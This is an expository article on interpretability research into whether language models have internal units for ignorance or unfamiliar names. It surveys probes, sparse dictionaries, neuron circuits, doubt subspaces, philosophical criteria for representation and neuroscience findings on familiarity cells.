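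Concepts discovered with a dictionary still need testing. Once researchers have found a concept this way, they can label examples of it and compare the dictionary feature with a probe. Developers who already have labels can skip the dictionary. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained one probe to locate claims in Gemma's replies that might be false and another to classify them. When the second probe flags a claim, the system has the model correct or retract it.

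### How learned dictionaries go wrong

A dictionary can only help us find concepts that it has learned as separate entries, and training doesn't guarantee that it learns the useful ones. One fault is splitting, where a larger dictionary may have separate entries for unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs but none for "unfamiliar name". Suppose each of these four entries is active on 90% of the unknown entities of its own type and on nothing else. The entity search scores each entry by its worst type, so all four would score 0, even though together they detect 90% of the unknown entities.

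Absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs, is harder to notice. Suppose the model represents an invented medicine as $u + m$, where $u$ stands for "unfamiliar name" and $m$ for "medicine". Two entries could rebuild this vector exactly, with a total penalty of $2\lambda$ under the scheme described earlier. A single entry in the direction $u + m$ rebuilds it just as well with a penalty of $\lambda$, so training favours that entry if the dictionary has room for it. The "unfamiliar name" feature then stays inactive on invented medicines, although the model represents them as unfamiliar. A researcher could mistake this for a gap in the model's knowledge of its limits.

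The entries also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B. The runs differed only in their random starting weights, yet the dictionaries shared only 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features and counted two features from different runs as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. The two figures come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, and a threshold of 0.7 allows matched directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart.

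Most of the GPT-2 features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The stable features contributed most to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing unstable features had little effect on either, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Their directions still filled much the same region of the activation space in each run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, so they weren't just noise. If a feature for unknown names failed to reappear in a new dictionary, the region around it might still carry the signal.

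The dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the activations, and no feature describes that part. In Kazei's search, it was about half of the variation. Researchers who trace circuits through features often treat this remainder as an extra unit. They can measure how much it contributes but can't tell what it represents.

Features can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues in which dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights produced features with plausible automatic descriptions. Even an untrained transformer gives the token "knowledge" its own vector, so a dictionary could learn a feature that is active only on that word. But an untrained network can't have learned which athletes are famous, so if its best "unknown" feature separated the names almost as well as the trained model's did, the feature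 would probably be responding to spelling.

A description can also miss what a feature does. Liu and Deng interpreted features from their weights alone, by checking which tokens each one promotes. In Gemma 2, only about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, though the exact share means little because Liu and Deng set the cut-offs themselves. When they removed features that had passed this test, the logit of the associated token changed more than it did for the matched control in 88% to 100% of pairs. Some of the features that promote no particular word may instead change which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, as the entity features seem to.

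### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers adopted dictionaries largely because superposition seemed to make single neurons too tangled to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons treated neurons unfairly. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. They mainly studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" and "The athlete that the manager" with "likes".

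They scored every unit on 300 pairs of sentences and kept those with the highest scores. On 40 new pairs, they set all the other units to their average activations. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb form, measured as a difference in logits, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{no units})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no units})}.$$

If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0 with every unit at its average, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is the same fraction calculated with the circuit removed and everything else kept, so it should be close to 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, which is as small as the circuits found with dictionary features.

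Two changes in method account for this. Earlier studies often treated the entries of an MLP block's output as neurons, but those entries belong to the residual stream, where no single axis is special. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the output projection, which are neurons in the sense used here, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

They also replaced integrated gradients, which need several passes through the model and can be noisy in deep networks, with RelP. RelP needs only one backward pass because it treats each nonlinear function as a straight line through zero, fitted to the current input. For example, SiLU turns a gate product of −3 into about −0.14, so RelP uses a slope of 0.047 and credits the gate with $-3 \times 0.047$, or about −0.14. The ordinary gradient at that point is about −0.088, which would credit the gate with +0.26 and get the sign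 wrong. Where a neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the credit for each to avoid counting their product twice. The researchers used these straight lines only to choose the neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model.

They then traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of just one neuron, in layer 23, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions.

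These results concern grammar and two-step factual recall, not ignorance. A circuit for ignorance might be much larger, because the text shows whether a subject is singular or plural but not whether the model can answer a question about a name. The method could still be applied to ignorance. When given paired inputs, RelP multiplies the slope by the difference in a neuron's activation between them. It can therefore credit a neuron that is active for Michael Jordan and inactive for Michael Dorvane. Integrated gradients starting from zero would miss that neuron on the question about Dorvane.

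Another option is to make the model itself simpler. Arora and colleagues point to work on transformers trained with sparse weights, where most weights are zero and each neuron interacts with few others. Such a model may be easier to trace, but its circuits may not match those of the chatbot a developer wants to understand.

### Several directions for doubt

A single feature or probe gives one number, which can't show why a model is unsure. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built a subspace, which is a small set of directions read together. It has one direction each for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. They needed no labelled answers. For each category, they took words that express doubt and words that express certainty, and found the directions in a middle layer that would make the model more likely to produce them. The difference between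 the directions for the two groups of words gave the direction for that category.

They read the subspace at the token that ends the model's written reasoning. If $\hat\alpha$ is the list of four readings, scaled to length 1, the doubt score is

$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \ln^2\bigl(1 + e^{2\hat\alpha_c}\bigr)}.$$

$A$ ranges from about 0.63, when all four readings are equally negative, to 2.63, when they are equally positive. Because of the scaling, a faint sign of ambiguity and a strong one both score 2.44 if the other three readings are zero. The final score multiplies $A$ by the average entropy of the model's predictions during its reasoning.

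Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.686 across three models and four sets of questions. Braun and colleagues therefore also made comparisons only among answers of similar length, which lowered the AUROC for length to 0.524.

| Model | Doubt score $A$ | Entropy | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.663 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
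| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.710 |
| Magistral Small | 0.676 | 0.626 | 0.683 |

The combination beat every other method tested, including a direction trained on labelled examples, but the gains were small, and it still ranked about a third of the pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. Steering along the directions made models hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions affect behaviour. But they come from words for doubt, and the score is measured after reasoning that may already contain such words. The score could therefore partly track doubt the model has already expressed rather than an earlier signal that it lacks the answer.

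### Which unit suits which question

A developer who wants to flag answers that are likely to be wrong should start with a probe, because its labels can come from the same model and the same kind of question. The other units become useful when the question changes:

| Question | Unit to try | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer likely to be wrong? | Probe on the activations | New names and topics |
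| What sets the wrong answers apart? | Dictionary features | New dictionaries with other random seeds |
| Which parts of the model produce a refusal? | MLP neurons | Removing the circuit, and grading the replies |
| What kind of doubt is present? | Subspace | Questions and replies with matched wording |

Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 may combine thousands of entries from its input vector, so it wouldn't show that the model has a single component for ignorance.

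## What would a selective unit show about the model?

If a neuron separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.99, researchers might say that it represents the model's ignorance. That could mean anything from a correlation between the neuron's activation and unanswerable questions to the model using that activation to determine whether to answer. Philosophers have proposed ways to test the stronger claims.

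### Three tests for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) suggests three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

A probe can establish the first. If $Z$ is whether the model can answer and $h$ is the activations, the information they share is

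$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ \ge\ H(Z) - L.$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before $h$ is known, $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and $L$ is the probe's average error in bits, which can't be smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. So if a probe has an error of 0.3 bits on new questions, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about $Z$. They might carry this information only because they carry information about fame.

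To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers change the activations so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for all other properties give almost the same output. If the replies get worse, the model was using the information. The condition on other probes is hard to meet with a single neuron. If the neuron is more active both for unfamiliar names and for unanswerable questions, probes for either property could rely on its activation, and changing it would affect both probes. Harding expects researchers to relax this condition in practice. They can partly make up for this by choosing questions on which the two properties differ.

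To test for misrepresentation, researchers take a question on which the activation is wrong, correct the activation, and check whether the reply improves. Claude's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's paper is close to such a case, because inhibiting the "known answer" features that were mistakenly active eventually made Claude refuse to answer. Harding's test would also require evidence that the change did not affect other properties.

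A unit can misrepresent a property only if it carries information about that property. Suppose a unit is active for invented athletes and inactive for every question about famous ones. In a mixed set of questions, it carries information about whether the model can answer, and it misrepresents this when the question is who taught Michael Jordan mathematics, because it stays inactive even though the model can't answer. In a set of questions about famous athletes only, the unit never changes, so it carries no such information and can't misrepresent anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to making representation depend on the task, because the resulting claims are less general and explain less. It also doesn't use the misrepresentation criterion. Task-dependent claims are less general, but when researchers have tested a unit on only one kind of question, they have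 evidence only for a narrow claim.

### Standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more than selectivity before calling an internal state belief-like. The state should be accurate, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it as a belief. Each standard is a matter of degree. The paper is about beliefs on whether statements are true, but the same standards can apply to a state that means "I can't answer this".

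Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier tests illustrate why accuracy isn't enough. Other researchers had trained probes to separate true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

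For ignorance, coherence would mean that rewording a question leaves the unit's activation roughly unchanged. If the model can't name the winner of a match, the unit should be active both for a question about the winner and for one about the winner and the stadium. Uniformity would mean that the same unit tracks ignorance about athletes, medicines and mathematics.

A signal for familiarity can generalize across domains and still depend on how a question begins. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, probes trained to separate famous from invented names in one domain, such as writers, scored an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on the others. The only large drops involved cities, where the prompts asked "what is" instead of "who is". When the questions about cities and writers had the same wording, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities.

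Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses grammatical information, because a belief's effect on the model's behavior also depends on its goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both a truthful model and a deceptive one. A model trained to be honest might decline when it lacks an answer, while one trained to always reply might give a vaguer answer, so a model could still be using a unit that has no effect on refusals.

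### The command neuron

Neuroscientists have a stricter test for a cell's control over behaviour. They call a nerve cell a command neuron if its activity is both necessary and sufficient for some behaviour. To test this, they record the cell during the behaviour, remove it to see whether the behaviour stops, and stimulate it to see whether the behaviour starts. The term dates from work on crayfish in 1964. In 1978, Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss insisted that a cell pass both the removal and the stimulation test, and researchers long disputed whether any cell did. Critics have argued that even the Mauthner cell, which is supposed to trigger a fish's escape turn, is neither necessary nor sufficient. Some researchers now prefer "command-like" for cells that share control with others.

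Ablation and steering are the equivalent tests in a language model. The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 looks command-like when researchers steer it strongly, but much less so at its natural values. Passing both tests would show only that a unit is a command unit for refusing, and it might be just as active when a model declines to explain how to pick a lock. A unit could also represent ignorance but fail both tests if other units carry the same signal.

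The different kinds of evidence therefore support different claims:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts whether the model can answer | The information is present | The model ignores it |
| One unit separates the two groups on new questions | The unit is selective | It responds to fame or spelling |
| Strong steering causes refusals | The unit can affect replies | Natural changes have no effect |
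| Natural changes alter the right replies, with other properties held constant | The model uses the unit for this purpose | Other units do the same job |
| Correcting the unit's mistakes improves replies | The unit can misrepresent what the model can answer | This holds only for the questions tested |

### Cells for old and new pictures

Unfamiliarity is probably the strongest alternative to ignorance as an explanation for an "unknown" unit, and some cells in the human brain respond to something similar. *Dataset of human medial temporal lobe single neuron activity during declarative memory* (Faraut, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings from 42 patients with epilepsy. The patients saw 100 pictures, then saw 50 of them again mixed with 50 new ones. They rated on a six-point scale how sure they were that each picture was old or new.

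Of 1,346 cells in the hippocampus and amygdala, 118 responded differently to old and new pictures, compared with about 67 expected by chance. Some fired more for old pictures and others for new ones. Their average AUROC was only 0.63, and it was higher when the patients were confident (0.66) than when they weren't (0.61). About 250 cells responded to the kind of picture, such as animals or cars. Twenty cells did both, about as many as would be expected if the two properties were unrelated. Most of the cells that signalled familiarity therefore carried little information about what was familiar.

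The result for the hippocampus is less certain. *Multimodal single-neuron, intracranial EEG, and fMRI brain responses during movie watching* reports a similar test in which 32 of 436 amygdala cells distinguished old from new pictures, significantly more than expected by chance. Only 14 of 238 hippocampal cells did, which was not significantly more than chance.

Other recordings separate familiarity from how a person acts on it. Rutishauser, Aflalo and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Neuron Representation of Memory Strength and Recognition Confidence*, found cells in the parietal cortex that tracked familiarity and confidence regardless of the action people used to report them. Layher, Skelin and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-selective neurons in the human medial frontal cortex track decision thresholds*, varied how strong a memory people should require before calling something familiar.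 Some cells tracked this threshold and others tracked the strength of the memory, in each case regardless of the other variable.

Language models can similarly have a signal for familiarity but rarely act on it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that probes could tell real from invented entities in every model family tested, but only Gemma-4-12B declined questions without special prompting. Steering that model along a familiarity direction at one layer raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, or lowered refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. The Bielik models also had a familiarity signal, but they declined only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented.

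### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

Memory researchers distinguish familiarity from recollection. *How do memory systems detect and respond to novelty?* defines familiarity as the feeling of having met something before, without further details, and recollection as retrieving information connected with it. A person can recognise a face without remembering the name, and a model can likewise recognise Michael Jordan's name without being able to name the person who taught him mathematics.

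*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes a real example of this difference. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify USTC Hackergame as a hacking contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real challenge titles from the 2023 contest. A unit that responded only to whether the contest's name was familiar could have had the same activation in both models.

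A model can also fail to produce a word it has stored. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) examines cases where models repeatedly fail to name a word but still recognise it. Recognition alone doesn't establish that the word is available, so the study also tests whether a hint giving the correct first part of the word helps more than one giving a wrong first part. It finds that neither the models' own reports nor signals computed from those reports reliably distinguish these failures from cases where the model doesn't recognise the word either. A unit labelled "ignorance" could be responding to either kind of failure.

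### An audit of one imagined unit

Imagine a neuron with an average activation of 5 on questions about invented athletes and 1 on questions about famous ones. Five rival explanations could account for this gap: odd spelling, an unfamiliar name, a difficult question, a habit of complying, or the start of a refusal phrase. To test them, a researcher can compare pairs of prompts and express each difference as a share of the original gap:

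$$r = \frac{\bar a_{\text{second}} - \bar a_{\text{first}}}{\bar a_{\text{invented}} - \bar a_{\text{famous}}}.$$

If the second prompt raises the activation by 2, $r$ is $2/4$, or 0.5. The table gives one pair for each test, along with each hypothesis's prediction and an imagined result. In practice, each row would need many pairs.

| Rival | First prompt | Second prompt | $r$ for ignorance | $r$ for rival | Imagined $r$ |
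|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd spelling | Which sport does Giannis Antetokounmpo play? | Which sport does Wilson Brown play? | about 1 | 0 or below | 0.9 |
| Unfamiliar name | Which sport did Michael Jordan play? | Who taught Michael Jordan mathematics? | about 1 | about 0 | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar name | Michael Dorvane plays tennis. Which sport does he play? | Michael Dorvane plays on Sundays. Which sport does he play? | about 1 | about 0 | 0.1 |
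| Difficult question | Which sport does Dorvane play? (after training on his sport) | Which sport does Tarvell play? (after training on his birthplace) | about 1 | about 0 | 0.1 |
| Habit of complying | I'm sure Jordan played in Chicago. Which sport did he play? | I'm sure Jordan played cricket. Which sport did he play? | about 0 | well above 0 | 0 |
| Refusal phrase | Answer in one word. Which sport did Jordan play? | Answer only "I don't know". Which sport did Jordan play? | about 0 | about 1 | 0.1 |

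The researcher should first sample the model's answers repeatedly to check that it can answer the questions it is supposed to know. Measuring the neuron's activation at the end of the question rather than at the name reduces the direct influence of odd spelling, so the study of Bielik used that position for its main results.

The first row is a strong test of whether the neuron responds to spelling, because the two hypotheses predict opposite results. Antetokounmpo is a famous basketball player with an unusual name, while Wilson Brown is an invented player with a plain one. The imagined neuron passes this test easily. The unknown feature in Gemma 2 was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", but such examples are less useful because a misspelling makes a name both odd and unfamiliar.

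In the second row, the name is equally famous in both prompts, but the model can answer only one of the questions. The neuron responds almost equally to both. This counts against the idea that the neuron tracks ignorance or question difficulty, because in either case it should respond more to the question about Jordan's teacher.

In the third row, one prompt contains the answer and the other contains an irrelevant detail. A neuron for "the model can't answer" should become inactive when the prompt contains the answer. If it stays active, it might be tracking unfamiliar names or whether the model remembers the answer, which adding the answer to the prompt doesn't change. The second row distinguishes between these two possibilities, because a neuron for missing memories should respond to the question about Jordan's teacher, and this one hardly does.

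In the fourth row, the researcher has trained the model on one fact about each of two invented people, choosing at random whose sport to include and mentioning both people equally often. The two names should then be about equally familiar, and the two questions equally difficult for anyone without that training. A neuron for ignorance would have to respond here, and because only the model's access to the answer differs, this row is the hardest to pass for the wrong reason.

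The last two rows concern behaviour. A neuron for compliance, as in one interpretation of H-Neurons, should respond when a user pushes for a false answer even though the model knows the right one. A neuron for refusing should respond to an instruction to decline. To separate refusing from its wording, the researcher could also have the model decline with "Pass". Refusals are a poor measure of ignorance, since Li reports that heavy safety training can hide tens of percentage points of what a model could otherwise answer.

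The imagined neuron therefore tracks unfamiliar names. It could still have had an AUROC of 0.99 in the original comparison.

### Self-knowledge or a statistic?

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that their entity features might be a form of self-knowledge, though perhaps one limited to recalling facts. Whether a name is familiar depends on what a particular model has learned, so a signal for familiarity carries information about that model as well as about the name.

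The signal may also reflect how much the model has just retrieved about a subject. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, early layers add facts about a subject to the vector at its name. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, these vectors were about 5% shorter when the model gave a wrong answer unrelated to anything it associated with the subject than when it answered correctly. A unit that measured how much the model had retrieved about Dorvane would track a state of the model. Relying on familiarity would not disqualify such a signal, since the cells that Faraut and colleagues recorded also varied with people's confidence.

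On the opposing view, the unit tracks a statistic about inputs that happens to match the model's limits. Wikipedia page views for a subject, which can be counted without access to the model, predicted those unrelated errors almost as well as a probe on Llama's activations (AUROC 0.87 versus 0.93). A signal of this kind will follow fame rather than ability when the two differ, as with obscure questions about famous people. The unknown-entity feature also comes before attention heads that extract facts from the name, so it can at most predict whether they will find the answer.

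Correlation alone can't show whether such a unit represents unfamiliarity accurately or the model's limits inaccurately. Harding draws partly on a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which what a unit represents depends on the information that explains why the system succeeds at what it learned to do. A base model learns to predict text, and familiarity may be enough to explain how the unit helps. A chat model trained to decline when its own answers are wrong succeeds only if it responds to its own limits. The same unit could therefore represent familiarity before chat training and inability to answer afterwards. But if most of the questions the model learned to decline were about obscure names, familiarity would explain its success just as well.

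A more direct way to test this dispute is to change what the model knows while keeping the question the same. If teaching a model which sport Dorvane plays made the unit less active on that question but not on questions about Dorvane's birthplace, it would be hard to argue that the unit responds only to the name. The known and unknown features in Gemma 2 have not passed such a test. For now, they look more like measures of how familiar a name is, which is at best a narrow kind of self-knowledge.

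### What an inactive unit leaves open

A developer can use the unit without resolving this dispute. If the unit is active, the system can search for the answer before replying, and an unnecessary search does little harm. Brzezinka found that a familiarity probe was competitive with other methods of deciding in advance whether a model should answer, although methods that examined the finished answer predicted errors better on average. A check like this would be most useful for models such as Bielik, which almost never decline to answer on their own.

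An inactive unit is much weaker evidence. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may write that he was born there, and a unit for unknown names would stay inactive because his name is familiar. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, the best probe for detecting such errors reached an AUROC of only 0.69 for Llama, and Wikipedia page views did no better than chance.

The study's counts give a sense of how often this could matter. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were errors based on an association with the subject, and 7,381 were other errors. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of the other errors and on 10% of everything else. About 95% of the answers are wrong when it is active, but only 61% are right when it is inactive. Even if the unit were active on all the other errors and nothing else, 29% of the answers given while it was inactive would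 be wrong.
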